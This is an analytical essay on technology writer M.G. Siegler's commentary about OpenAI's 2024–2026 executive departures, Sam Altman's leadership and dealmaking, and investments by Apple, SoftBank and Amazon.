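# M.G. Siegler on Sam Altman's leadership and the OpenAI executive departures

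## Who M.G. Siegler is and who left OpenAI in 2024

M.G. Siegler is an American technology writer and investor who publishes Spyglass, a website and newsletter on technology, media and artificial intelligence. In 2024 he used it to follow OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, as its chief scientist, chief technology officer and several other senior people left. He tried to explain why they were leaving, and he often wrote about Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief executive. He wrote from outside the company and relied mostly on other people's reporting.

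OpenAI started as a nonprofit. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, but he returned within days. When senior staff began to leave six months later, outsiders looked to each departure for clues about how he was running the company.

### From reporter to investor to writer

Siegler grew up in Ohio and studied at the University of Michigan. He worked as a web developer before turning to journalism. He wrote for two news sites that cover startups and their investors, VentureBeat from 2007 and TechCrunch from 2009. In October 2011, aged 29, he joined his former TechCrunch boss, Michael Arrington, at CrunchFund, a new venture capital fund (Primack, 2011, *Q&A with MG Siegler*). Venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies, expecting a few big successes to pay for the many failures.

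He was a founding partner at CrunchFund and stayed for about 19 months. In an announcement that Gruber (2013) quoted in May 2013, Siegler wrote that he had enjoyed the work so much that he was joining Google Ventures as a general partner. The firm, now called GV, is the venture arm of Google's parent company, Alphabet. He remained a partner there until 2024.

GV's *M.G. Siegler*, an old profile on the firm's website, says he concentrated on early investments in consumer products. The companies he backed include the messaging service Slack and the payments company Stripe. The profile credits him with "a reporter's sensibility". It also quotes him saying he wants founders who can communicate well, which he called an overlooked skill, because they have to persuade users, rally a team and raise the next round of money. This is useful background to his extensive later writing about Altman, whose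 fundraising became one of his regular subjects.

Spyglass launched in 2024, according to its companion newsletter, Afterthoughts. In his launch post, *In From the Cold*, Siegler described it as a link blog, a column and a newsletter in one. He took the short comment attached to a link from John Gruber's site Daring Fireball, and the longer business analysis from Ben Thompson's Stratechery. His third model was Matt Levine, a former Goldman Sachs banker who writes about finance for Bloomberg with an insider's knowledge. After a dozen years in venture capital, Siegler wanted to do something similar for startups. He wrote that he was returning as "a writer who invests, rather than an investor who writes". He had also moved his family from the San Francisco Bay Area to London, partly because he felt he was losing perspective on the industry around him. Spyglass' *About* page still presents the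 site as a view from outside Silicon Valley by someone who spent years inside it. Readers can now pay $10 a month for full access.

In a footnote to the launch post, Siegler argued that people who know exactly what is going on at a company have little reason to share it and often good reason to keep quiet. Those who are eager to share tend to know less, or to have a bias they have not noticed. He put himself partly in the first group, since there were things he still could not talk about. He said he aimed to offer information or insight that would "be proven right in the end". A forecaster might set himself that standard. Meeting it takes fewer documents and interviews than a newspaper would expect from a reporter, and later events can show him to be wrong.

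### How he reads a company

His August 2024 post, *OpenAI Generates More Turmoil*, shows how he works. "I'll leave the reporting to the reporters," Siegler wrote, before trying to read "between the lines". He relied on public or second-hand information. He reread the 2015 blog post announcing OpenAI and checked what had become of the people it named, in one case using a LinkedIn page. He drew on remarks that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had made to investors about the cost of training AI models, and he passed on what he called "whispers" about OpenAI's plans. Then, as an investor would, he asked how fast the company was burning cash and who would supply the next few billion dollars. He considered Microsoft, Apple, Saudi money and the Japanese investment group SoftBank as possible sources.

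A month later, in *OpenAI's Messy Metamorphosis*, Siegler (2024) did much the same with a single *New York Times* story. Cade Metz and Mike Isaac had reported that OpenAI employed more than 1,700 people and that 80 percent of them had joined after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Siegler calculated that about 1,360 employees had been there for less than two years, at a company nearly nine years old. He also listed the ways in which OpenAI differed from the startups he knew. A startup's main backer and founding chief executive normally own shares in it, but he pointed out that neither Microsoft nor Altman held any equity in OpenAI. Siegler had no sources of his own for the post. He added the comparison with ordinary startups, and its value depends on how well he knows them.

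This kind of inference is weakest when it concerns what two people said in private. In January 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, the AI startup that OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati went on to lead, fired one of its co-founders, Barret Zoph, and OpenAI promptly rehired him. In *OpenAI Transfers Their Drama IP to Thinking Machines Lab*, Siegler drew on press reports and a staff memo by Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications. He guessed that Zoph had told Murati he might leave and that the company had fired him before he could. "All speculation, of course," he added. Within days he had to append an update because newer reports gave a different account of the firing. To his credit, he had labelled the guess as speculation and left the original text in place for readers to compare. Still, the episode is a reason to be cautious about his accounts of people's motives.

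In the same post, Siegler disclosed that GV had invested in Thinking Machines Lab, but wrote that the deal was done after he left and that he had no insider knowledge of the company. He did not say there whether he keeps any financial interest in GV's funds. His larger connection is to Google, which competes directly with OpenAI in AI models. Google's parent company owns GV, where he had been a partner for more than a decade. He included no similar disclosure about Google in his August and September 2024 posts on OpenAI, although he had left GV only that year. He still invests, so he may have other holdings relevant to the companies he covers.

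Siegler's background probably gives readers little reason to doubt his facts, since he relied on material that anyone could check. As a former Google investor, he might enjoy OpenAI's difficulties more than a neutral observer would, but that is hard to establish from the posts. His professional habits seem more likely to affect his judgement. After a dozen years of buying shares in startups, he has a settled idea of what a normal one is, and he repeatedly measures OpenAI against it.

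### Nonprofit control and the November 2023 ouster

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation, and its founders promised work free of any need to make a financial return. The research proved expensive, and by 2019 the leadership had concluded that it needed outside money, probably in huge amounts. As Fortune (2023) explained, OpenAI then created a for-profit subsidiary that limited how much investors could earn. The nonprofit's board governed both the charity and the business. Most of its directors were independent, and the independent directors owned no stake in the company. The board's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people across the board) benefits all of humanity. Because the board did not answer to shareholders, as a conventional board does, Microsoft could put billions of dollars into OpenAI without getting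 a vote on who ran it. The arrangement lasted until 28 October 2025, when OpenAI gave its business ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the change left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with 26 percent of the company and the right to appoint its directors. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman because, according to its statement (OpenAI, 2023), he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The four directors who removed him were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman of the board; Brockman quit in protest. The directors declined to give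 specifics, and within two days they had replaced Murati with a second interim chief, Emmett Shear. O'Brien (2023) reported in *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* that on the Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's backer, moved to hire Altman and Brockman and offered a place to any colleague who wanted to follow them. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign. Sutskever signed too and said he regretted his part in the removal. By late Tuesday Altman had an agreement to return under a new board, which kept only D'Angelo from the old one. The directors had the legal right to fire Altman, but they could not make the decision hold when the staff could leave together and Microsoft was ready to employ them.

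### The departures

When Altman formally returned as chief executive, he wrote a message to the staff, which OpenAI published alongside one from the new chairman, Bret Taylor. Altman confirmed that Murati would return as chief technology officer and that Sutskever would leave the board, though he hoped to keep working with Sutskever. He described Brockman as his partner in running the company and thanked a leadership team, listed by first name, that was "clearly ready to run the company without me". He also said with some pride that OpenAI had lost no employees over the affair.

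Seven senior people then left or stepped away between May and September 2024. Altman's message had mentioned all of them except Zoph.

| Date announced (2024) | Person | Position at OpenAI | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist | Left |
| 14 May | Jan Leike | Head of alignment, co-leader of the Superalignment team | Left |
| 5 August | John Schulman | Co-founder and researcher | Left for Anthropic, a rival AI company |
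| 5–6 August | Greg Brockman | Co-founder and president | Took leave until the end of the year |
| 25 September | Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | Left |
| 25 September | Bob McGrew | Chief research officer | Left |
| 25 September | Barret Zoph | Vice president of research | Left |

Sutskever had been with OpenAI from the start, first as research director. Metz (2024) reported in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that Jakub Pachocki, who had joined in 2017 and was by then research director, would succeed him as chief scientist. Leike announced his departure immediately afterward, in a post that Fortune (2024) quoted the next day: "I resigned." The two men had led the Superalignment team together, which worked on how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. That work is part of alignment, the wider effort to make AI systems behave as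 people intend. Leike explained his resignation three days after Sutskever's exit, and Goldman and Kahn (2024) covered his account in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. Sutskever later founded a startup called Safe Superintelligence, and Leike joined Anthropic.

The August changes came almost together. Schulman, who had spent nearly nine years at OpenAI and was instrumental in launching ChatGPT, announced his move on a Monday, Windows Central noted. Brockman, unlike the others, said he was taking a sabbatical and would come back. He did, and he is still OpenAI's president. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*, added a third name that week, Peter Deng, the vice president of consumer product. Deng drew less attention than the two founders. A fuller list of the year's departures would include him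 and a number of researchers below the executive level.

Then, on a single Wednesday in September, OpenAI lost Murati, its technology chief, and the two executives named with her in the table. She had worked there for six and a half years and, as O'Brien (2024) recalled in *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving*, had run the company for a few days during the November 2023 ouster. In a note to staff quoted by Hetzner (2024) in *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*, Altman wrote that Murati had told him only that morning, and he acknowledged that such an abrupt change was not natural.

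After the August announcements, Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing TechCrunch, counted three of the original 11 founders still at OpenAI, while Siegler counted two because he left out Brockman, who was on leave.

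## Siegler's explanation of the departures

Siegler thought people were leaving mainly because OpenAI had started as one kind of organisation and become another. He developed this structural explanation in four Spyglass posts between June and September 2024, each written in response to current news. He first raised it in an aside about Sutskever's new company. By September he was calling it obvious, although he had learned little more about why anyone had resigned.

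### Sutskever goes back to the start

In June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI, Sutskever told Ashlee Vance of Bloomberg about his new company, Safe Superintelligence, which would do research and sell nothing until it had built a safe AI system more capable than people. In *'OpenAI Original'*, Siegler compared it to Coca-Cola Classic, the name under which Coca-Cola brought back its old recipe in the 1980s after New Coke failed. In his comparison, OpenAI had changed the recipe and Sutskever was bringing back the original. Vance had already called the venture a throwback to OpenAI's original idea. He had also explained that OpenAI moved away from that idea because computing power cost so much that the company tied itself to Microsoft and needed products to sell. Siegler mostly added the Coca-Cola joke, but he kept developing the idea behind it for the rest of the summer.

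Siegler also reconsidered Sutskever's departure. In May Altman had told the staff, in a message that OpenAI (2024) published, that Sutskever was going to work on "something personally meaningful". Siegler called it a "fairly awkward departure" and suspected that the company had chosen words to suggest Sutskever was leaving AI altogether. He thought that was never likely, because Sutskever was arguably the best in the world at this work and "You don't just give that up and walk away." His suspicion is only a guess. Sutskever told Vance that Altman knew about the new company "in broad strokes", so Altman may have been keeping a colleague's plans private.

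At this stage Siegler was close to the safety explanation, which holds that people left because OpenAI put products ahead of safety work. He presumed that Sutskever's team thought OpenAI had stopped doing the safety work they wanted, and he joked that they might call it "Unsafe Superintelligence". The two explanations overlap, since a company that needs revenue may well neglect safety. But if the trouble is a nonprofit trying to be a business, becoming an ordinary business should ease it, whereas someone worried about safety would expect that to make things worse. Siegler hardly mentioned safety in his next three posts.

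Leike had made the safety case more publicly than anyone. When he resigned in May, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). None of Siegler's four posts mentions him, and a search of Spyglass for 14 to 24 May 2024 found no post on his resignation. Siegler was writing about OpenAI at the time. The day after the company launched GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT's new talking assistant, he defended people who were excited by the assistant's likeness to the film *Her* in *GPT-4o & the End of 'Her'*. On 20 May, *'Sky' Gets Called to the Sky* (Siegler, 2024) covered one of the assistant's voices, which OpenAI was withdrawing because it sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson. Neither post mentions Leike. Siegler may have commented on him elsewhere, and there is no basis for guessing whether he agreed with Leike.

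### Counting the founders

After Schulman's exit and Brockman's leave, Siegler went one at a time through the 11 people named in OpenAI's 2015 announcement, in *OpenAI Generates More Turmoil*:

| Person | Role in the 2015 announcement | Position in August 2024, according to Siegler |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman | Chief technology officer | On sabbatical after 9 years |
| Ilya Sutskever | Research director | Left a few months earlier, after 8.5 years |
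| Trevor Blackwell | Founding member | Left in 2017 |
| Vicki Cheung | Founding member | Left in 2017 |
| Andrej Karpathy | Founding member | Left in 2017, returned in 2023 for just under a year |
| Durk Kingma | Founding member | Left in 2018 |
| John Schulman | Founding member | Had just left, after almost 9 years |
| Pamela Vagata | Founding member | Gone, perhaps after less than a year |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Founding member | Still at OpenAI |
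| Sam Altman | Co-chair | Chief executive |
| Elon Musk | Co-chair | Quit the board in 2018 |

Altman and Zaremba were the only co-founders still working at OpenAI. Siegler counted five who had left in the early years, excluding Musk, whose exit he considered a different story. One of the five, Karpathy, had returned, so six co-founders had stayed or come back. Four of those six (Brockman, Karpathy, Schulman and Sutskever) had then left or gone on leave within months. Siegler wrote that this "says... something".

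Siegler thought the departures showed that the founders had joined a mission "opposed to having anything to do with the business" and had then watched OpenAI go into business. He conceded that most companies change as they grow, but said few begin with such strict public promises. He also noted that several of the original team were at startups pursuing OpenAI's first goal, and that many OpenAI people had moved to Anthropic, which he described as a product of the same tension.

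Siegler allowed for other causes. Some departures, "certainly Sutskever", were fallout from the November 2023 ouster. People might be burned out, as Brockman had implied. Early employees had also been able to sell some of their stakes to outside investors, and those who had made a fortune could afford to stop working. Siegler was not quite satisfied with that explanation, because OpenAI "was never supposed to be about the money". He was also unsure why people were leaving that summer in particular. It might be chance or related to rumours that OpenAI was about to become a for-profit company. Musk had just revived his lawsuit against OpenAI, and Siegler wondered whether the same rumours had prompted that.

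His count of four out of six is accurate, but it makes the exodus look larger than it was. Karpathy had been gone for most of the difficult years. Brockman came back in November 2024, which made three co-founders at the company, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI co-founder returns to startup after monthslong leave* (2024). Without Karpathy, five founders had stuck with OpenAI since 2015, and two had resigned by the end of 2024. Siegler himself attributed Sutskever's exit partly to the ouster. That leaves Schulman as the one reasonably clear example of what he describes, and Schulman went to Anthropic, which was also raising large sums and, as Siegler observed, had "a similar group of investors". He thought this must sting for the people still at OpenAI. It is also a problem for his explanation, because a founder who objected to mixing research with business would have found the same mixture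 at Anthropic.

The departures of 2017 and 2018 came before OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, so that change cannot have caused them. Siegler suggested that the first years were hard perhaps because the founders had shut business out. He was therefore blaming the nonprofit structure for the early departures and the move away from it for those of 2024. Both could be true, but an explanation that can account for departures under either structure is hard to disprove, and he offered no testimony from any of the founders to support it.

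Siegler proposed a remedy in the post's subtitle, writing that it was "probably time to change that non-profit structure for good". Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding promises, but Siegler thought those promises had been a mistake for a company that was going to need billions of dollars. He wanted OpenAI to finish becoming a normal business.

By 2026, two founders again remained, though they were a different pair. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* listed them as Altman and Brockman. Zaremba had moved to the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, where Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, found him preparing a large philanthropic programme on "AI resilience". Whether he counts as having left depends on whether the Foundation counts as OpenAI, which in 2015 consisted only of the nonprofit.

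### "Pretty common"

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the *New York Times* that gaining and losing people like this was "pretty common" and that the company was simply under "such bright lights". This growing-pains explanation irritated Siegler. In *OpenAI's Messy Metamorphosis*, published on 3 September 2024, he agreed that all startups have growing pains but argued that OpenAI's were unusual. Most startups, he argued, do not lose nearly the whole founding team just as they break through, face a coup by their board, get sued twice by a co-founder, or depend on one of the world's largest companies for money while competing with it for customers.

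He then attributed the upheaval partly to the frenzy around AI and partly to "the swirl around Sam Altman" and the history with Musk. The largest cause, he thought, was that OpenAI's original setup no longer matched the company it had become. He wrote that this was "obviously" why many of the early team had left. In August he had written only that the exits "would seem" to stem from the old nonprofit status. The stronger wording did not rest on new evidence about anyone's motives. He opened the September post by saying there was "not much new" in the *Times* story it was based on.

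Much of Siegler's reply also doesn't address Kwon's point, which was about people joining and leaving. Lawsuits, Microsoft's lack of equity and OpenAI's rivalry with Microsoft make OpenAI an unusual company, but they are not examples of turnover. Only the loss of the founders answers Kwon directly, and Siegler gave no figures on how often other startups lose theirs.

The share of staff hired since ChatGPT, which he found "mildly terrifying", doesn't settle the argument either. A company that nobody ever left would reach the same 80 percent by growing fivefold, and growth was the explanation Kwon offered. The figure does support Siegler's narrower point that this was no longer the same group of people. The staff had more than doubled since the ouster, so over half of the September 2024 staff must have joined after it. Few of these newer employees could have felt that the company had broken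 promises it made in 2015.

Siegler later supplied some evidence for Kwon's side. In January 2026, writing about the departures from Murati's startup, Thinking Machines Lab, he observed that every AI research lab except Anthropic seemed to be losing co-founders, and added, "Read into that what you will". Safe Superintelligence had lost one to Meta. Thinking Machines had lost three in about a year, half of the six founders listed in Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab*. Neither company had turned from a charity into a business. Competition for a small number of valuable researchers is enough to explain much of this, and Kahn and Goldman's *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (2026) presented the Thinking Machines exits as part of a "cutthroat struggle for AI talent". That competition was probably stronger in 2026 than in 2024, so the comparison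 is imperfect, but it makes the loss of founders look less peculiar to OpenAI than Siegler had supposed. Senior people also kept leaving OpenAI after it completed its for-profit conversion, as Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported, although by Siegler's account the tension should have eased by then.

### Three exits and a leak

In September, Murati, McGrew and Zoph announced that they were leaving OpenAI. The same day, Bloomberg reported that the company was discussing a for-profit restructuring that might give Altman a 7 percent stake. In *OpenAI's Wild Ride*, written within about 12 hours, Siegler asked how much of this was coincidence.

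Altman said the three had made their decisions "independently of each other and amicably". Siegler noted that this came in a second version of Altman's statement, reissued to cover McGrew and Zoph as well as Murati. He had other reasons for doubt, and called the circumstances "strange coincidences, if nothing else". All three had been giving press interviews about OpenAI's new products in the previous weeks, which people don't usually do when they are about to leave. Many others had already left that year. He also could not see why Murati would choose "a seemingly random Wednesday" that was also the day the equity news leaked.

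But Siegler quoted Murati's reasons for leaving, as Altman had relayed them, and found them fair enough. Her reasons were that there was never a good time to go, a slower exit would have leaked, and she wanted to leave while the company was doing well. OpenAI had just released its o1 model and a long-delayed voice feature, and it was close to raising a great deal of money. Siegler said coincidence was "certainly possible" and that later reporting might turn up more, or less.

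People who have been thinking about leaving often wait for a big release to ship, and once one executive goes, others may decide not to stay for the reorganisation. This is a likelier explanation for the cluster of exits than pure chance or a shared protest. The leak needs no special explanation either, since OpenAI was negotiating with investors, the restructuring was part of those talks, and reporters were pressing everyone involved.

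Siegler explained the underlying cause by repeating his passage from 3 September, including the line about a company set up one way and turned into another. This explanation fits Murati less well than the founders, because she arrived more than two years after the founding promises and, as technology chief, had been one of the main public faces of the company's products. She may still have disliked the move to a for-profit company, but nothing in the post shows that she did. Siegler also quoted a *Wall Street Journal* report that she had complained to directors about Altman's leadership, which points to a different cause. He did not choose between the two explanations.

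### Where Murati went

Near the end of the post, Siegler suggested that where Murati ended up might be the most telling thing. If she went to a competitor, he wrote, "that probably won't be a coincidence!" In a footnote, he called this "wild speculation" and allowed that she might do something completely different, adding, "Maybe she'll start her own thing too".

Murati did start her own company, unveiling Thinking Machines Lab on 18 February 2025. She became chief executive, Zoph chief technology officer, and Schulman, who had left Anthropic after about six months, chief scientist. Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025) put the company's staff at about 30, a number of them from OpenAI. The company said it wanted to build AI that works with people instead of "focusing solely on making fully autonomous AI systems".

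Murati did not join an existing rival, so the condition in Siegler's test was met only on a loose reading that counts founding one. A month after Thinking Machines launched, Siegler included it in *The OpenAI Constellations* among the offshoots doing "essentially what OpenAI started", though he admitted that some of them would dispute this. He did not mention his test. He valued the company, which had no product yet, at roughly $9 billion on the basis of press reports. It later released Tinker, a tool that developers use to train and adapt AI models. Ghaffary (2026) reported in *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* that the company released that model in July 2026. By then it was plainly a competitor to OpenAI, though a much smaller one.

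Even a clear result would have shown little about why Murati left, because she was likely to end up at an AI company whether she had left over the restructuring, over Altman or to run something herself. Siegler had assumed in June that Sutskever would stay in AI because he thought someone that good would not leave the field at such a moment, and the same reasoning applies to Murati.

Zoph's part in the new company is better evidence, at least on the narrower question of whether the departures were a coincidence. Two of the three people who resigned on the same day were running a startup together within five months, which makes it harder to believe that their decisions were unrelated, though they may have agreed to work together only after leaving. Their partnership does not suggest that the nonprofit structure was the reason they left. Safe Superintelligence, which put off selling anything,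 looks like an attempt to recover the OpenAI of 2015, but Thinking Machines only partly does. Its founders complained that knowledge of how to train the most advanced systems was concentrated in a few labs, and they promised to be open about their work, which is close to the spirit of OpenAI's original announcement. But they also set out to raise money for products from the beginning, and Siegler put the first sum at about $1 billion.

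In January 2026, Zoph returned to OpenAI, less than three months after it completed its for-profit conversion. If he left in 2024 because OpenAI was turning into an ordinary business, it is strange that he came back after it had become one. But he had just lost his job at Thinking Machines and may have cared more about finding another.

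## Siegler on Altman as leader and dealmaker

Siegler rates Altman very highly as a fundraiser but has been much more reserved about how Altman manages people. In 2024, Siegler usually raised the subject only in response to someone else's reporting, and he often passed the report on without giving his own view.

### The "swirl"

Siegler ranked "the swirl around Sam Altman" below OpenAI's change of structure as a cause of the company's turmoil, but he didn't define the phrase. It could mean the constant press attention on Altman or complaints from people who work for him, and only the complaints would count against him as a manager.

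Siegler blamed OpenAI's structure for the November 2023 ouster as well. In *OpenAI's Wild Ride*, he wrote that the merits of the coup "still aren't fully clear" but that it would "without question" never have happened at a normal startup. He has a point about the board's unusual power, but that only explains how the directors were able to fire Altman. They said they fired him because he had not been candid with them, and a board of investors might have objected to that too.

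Siegler's closest reading of Altman's own words is in the same post, where he highlighted phrases in the statement on Murati's exit. One was Altman's remark that she had told him "this morning", which convinced Siegler that nobody had planned a handover. Siegler wrote that, "to his credit", Altman admitted that such an abrupt exit wasn't natural. Altman deserves that credit, but the admission was easy to make, because employees had already greeted the news with a "WTF" emoji on the company's internal chat, according to the Bloomberg story Siegler quoted.

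He also quoted a much more damaging report from the *Wall Street Journal*, which cited people close to the company. It said that before the ouster, Murati had taken concerns about Altman's leadership to some of the directors, described some of his tactics as psychologically abusive, and said she was likely to leave. The *Journal* also gave her a significant role in the ouster, whereas Siegler had just written that by most accounts she took no part in it. He called the excerpt "worth noting" but did not address the contradiction. He had no means of checking the anonymous sources, so it was reasonable not to give a verdict. Still, an executive's complaint about her boss is more direct evidence of why she might leave than anything Siegler inferred from the company's history.

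### The Johansson dispute

Siegler was more openly critical in May 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated a talking version of ChatGPT with a voice called Sky. Many listeners thought it sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who plays an AI assistant in the film *Her*. Altman had encouraged the comparison by posting only "her" on the day of the demonstration. When OpenAI withdrew the voice a week later, Siegler at first thought the withdrawal was a pity. OpenAI had hired a different actress, and he doubted that Johansson could win a lawsuit.

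Siegler changed his tone the next day, after Johansson released a statement. She said Altman had asked her to voice the system the previous September and she had declined. According to her statement, he contacted her agent two days before the demonstration to ask her to reconsider, but OpenAI went ahead before they could speak. Siegler now thought it looked as if the company had found another way to get nearly the same voice, and he wrote that Altman's post made everything "about a million times worse".

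Later that week, Siegler thought newly released documents supported OpenAI's case, at least "for now". But he still thought Altman had shown poor judgement in public, and in his newsletter *The Scarlett Letters* (2024) he called Altman's post a founder's "self-own with three letters". Siegler did not, in either of his own posts, connect the dispute with the old board's complaint about candour, though that complaint was only six months old and Johansson was describing private dealings the public had not known about.

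### A second chief executive

In May 2025 Altman hired Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart and sat on OpenAI's board, as CEO of applications. He wrote in a message OpenAI published that she would report to him, and added, "I remain the CEO of OpenAI". Siegler suspected from the start that she would eventually take over the whole company.

Siegler set out his reasons that November in an edition of his newsletter, *Signal* (2025). *Wired* had asked Simo whether she would consider the top job, and she replied that she could not do what Altman does. Siegler believed her, since "no one can cut deals and raise money quite like Sam Altman". But he noticed that she hadn't said no, and he wondered who would be chief executive if OpenAI went public. Three weeks later, Altman gave him more reason to wonder by telling a podcast that his excitement about running a public company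 was "0%" (Fortune, 2025).

By March 2026 Siegler thought the "Fidji Simo era" might have begun. At the start of *OpenAI's Odyssey*, he wrote that her title had perhaps pointed to what the job really was, "the CEO in all but name", then joked that she had the name too. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) described much the same arrangement in his newsletter, calling Simo "arguably de facto CEO", with Altman handling funding and research. John Gruber disagreed. In Daring Fireball's *Business Insider Profiles Fidji Simo, OpenAI’s ‘CEO of Applications’* (2026), he wrote that she did not seem to be Altman's equal. According to the Business Insider profile, Simo oversaw nearly two-thirds of the company. She said that Altman deferred to her when he had no strong view and that they would "debate it out" when he did, which suggests that she was probably not chief executive in all but name.

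Simo went on medical leave in April and has since left the job. By August, Brockman had gathered power as other executives left, as The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner* described. Siegler's guess about the succession has so far proved wrong, partly because of an illness he could not have foreseen. His observation that Altman was leaving much of the daily business to somebody else was better founded.

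### Altman's sales pitch

Two days before Murati resigned, Altman published an essay, "The Intelligence Age", suggesting that superintelligence might arrive within "a few thousand days". In *An AI Call to Arms*, Siegler considered whether the funding round or the recent release of the o1 model explained the essay's timing, and settled on the United Nations debate about to open in New York. He thought the real message, beneath the promises, was a request for governments to help with power and other infrastructure. He called this "self-serving" but preferred it to the European Union's approach of regulating AI.

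Siegler was also lenient about the timetable. He asked ChatGPT what the date would be in a few thousand days and got 11 December 2032, which assumed 3,000 days, the bare minimum in his view. He thought anything under 10,000 days would also qualify, which stretched the forecast to February 2052, and Altman had added that it might take longer still. Siegler thought the vagueness protected Altman from disappointing anyone and that the stakes justified the risk of over-promising, though he could have objected that such a loose forecast is nearly worthless. An investor might judge a founder's pitch this way, but a reader trying to decide whether Altman can be trusted would want a stricter test.

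### The 7 percent stake

The 7 percent stake that Bloomberg reported on the day of the three resignations would have been worth $10.5 billion at OpenAI's rumoured valuation of $150 billion. Siegler doubted that it came to just over $10 billion by chance. He presumably suspected that someone had started with the sum and worked back to the percentage.

Siegler had been expecting something like this. About ten days earlier he had asked what a for-profit conversion would mean for Altman's holding, and he recalled older rumours about giving him "skin in the game". Altman's lack of shares had struck him as odd because investors normally want a chief executive to gain and lose with them. It isn't odd for the leader of a charity to have no stake, though, and having none helped Altman argue that he wasn't doing the work for the money. A grant of $10 billion would have made OpenAI look more ordinary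 to investors, but it would also have strengthened the case of anyone who thought OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

Altman soon denied that he was getting a "giant equity stake". In an update on 27 September, Siegler pointed out that Altman was saying only that there were no plans for one at that moment. Bret Taylor, the chairman, had told CNBC that the board was discussing equity for Altman, without specific figures. Siegler saw "a lot of wiggle room" in these statements, and he was right that they were compatible. When OpenAI described its ownership after converting in October 2025, it gave no separate figure for Altman.

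Siegler also warned that Musk would go "berserker mode" if the conversion and the stake went through. Musk took OpenAI to trial in the spring of 2026. He wanted $150 billion in damages paid to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure undone, but the jury ruled against him, Fortune (2026) reported. Siegler's prediction was fairly safe because Musk had already sued twice when he made it.

### Apple comes and goes

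Siegler's forecasts about who would fund OpenAI are easier to check than his views on Altman's character. He first suggested in May 2024 that Apple might invest. When the *Wall Street Journal* reported in late August that Apple was in talks to invest, he responded with *Of Course Apple is Investing in OpenAI*.

Siegler suspected that Apple had a handshake agreement to join OpenAI's next funding round. Apple was about to build ChatGPT into the iPhone, and OpenAI had offered Phil Schiller, a senior Apple executive, a seat as a board observer. The offer had since lapsed, perhaps because Microsoft objected. Board observers hear nearly everything about a company's business, and Siegler thought, from his years as an investor, that OpenAI would not give Apple that access in return for the iPhone partnership alone.

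In a follow-up, *Apple and OpenAI Now Have a Way for Money to Change Hands*, he added a motive for Apple to invest. Neither company was paying the other for the partnership, but every question from an iPhone user would add to OpenAI's computing bill. By investing, Apple could cover some of that cost indirectly. He didn't think Apple cared much about the financial return.

Apple dropped out a month later, just before the round of about $6.5 billion was due to close. Siegler wrote in *Apple Balks and Walks from OpenAI Investment* that the timing suggested "the latest sudden executive departures" were the last straw. If so, Altman lost one of the most valuable backers he could have found because of the exits. But the *Journal* had reported only that Apple "recently" left the talks, which could have been before Murati resigned. Siegler also listed other irritants, any of which might have been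 enough to make Apple leave, including OpenAI's messy structure, the withdrawn board seat and the risk that Apple's stake would put off rivals such as Google from supplying AI for the iPhone.

So Siegler was right that Apple was interested but wrong that it would invest. In December 2025 he was still wondering whether Apple would "revisit". In August 2024 he had also suggested "the Saudis" and SoftBank, which he called "the ultimate backstop". SoftBank did become a large investor. The Saudi suggestion is harder to judge, because he didn't name a country when he later expected "more sovereign wealth funds" to invest. He had offered all three only as possibilities, and few other investors could have supplied the sums he had in mind.

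### Amazon and conflicts of interest

In late 2025 Siegler predicted that "Google and/or Amazon" were weeks from investing in OpenAI. On 17 December *The Information* reported that Amazon was in talks to invest $10 billion or more. "I predicted it", Siegler wrote in *Conflicts & Interests in AI*, adding that he was mainly impressed by his timing.

Siegler was celebrating at the same stage as he had with Apple, when there were talks but no deal. This time the deal happened, and it was much larger. By late January the figure under discussion had risen to $50 billion, according to Axios' *Amazon bets on OpenAI even as Wall Street cools* (2026), and the companies announced an agreement at the end of February. Amazon committed $15 billion up front, and the remaining $35 billion depended on a series of later triggers, according to GeekWire's account of the regulatory filings, reposted in Climateer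 Investing's *Filings* (2026). Siegler was right about the investor, though the agreement took about ten weeks from the first report of talks.

Amazon was already the largest shareholder in Anthropic, OpenAI's close competitor, and Microsoft had agreed to invest in Anthropic too. Siegler recalled a saying attributed to the venture capitalist John Doerr, "No conflict, no interest", and argued that because of AI, investors no longer avoided backing rivals, or even tried to appear to. AI companies now burned so much money that they had to take it from anyone who had it. In *Big Tech's Big Hedge with Big AI*, he summed up the investors' reasoning as "If you can't beat them, be in them." A company with a stake in several AI developers is protected if one of them displaces its own products. Siegler guessed that Amazon had further motives, such as getting OpenAI to use its Trainium chips or stopping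 Google from dominating the market.

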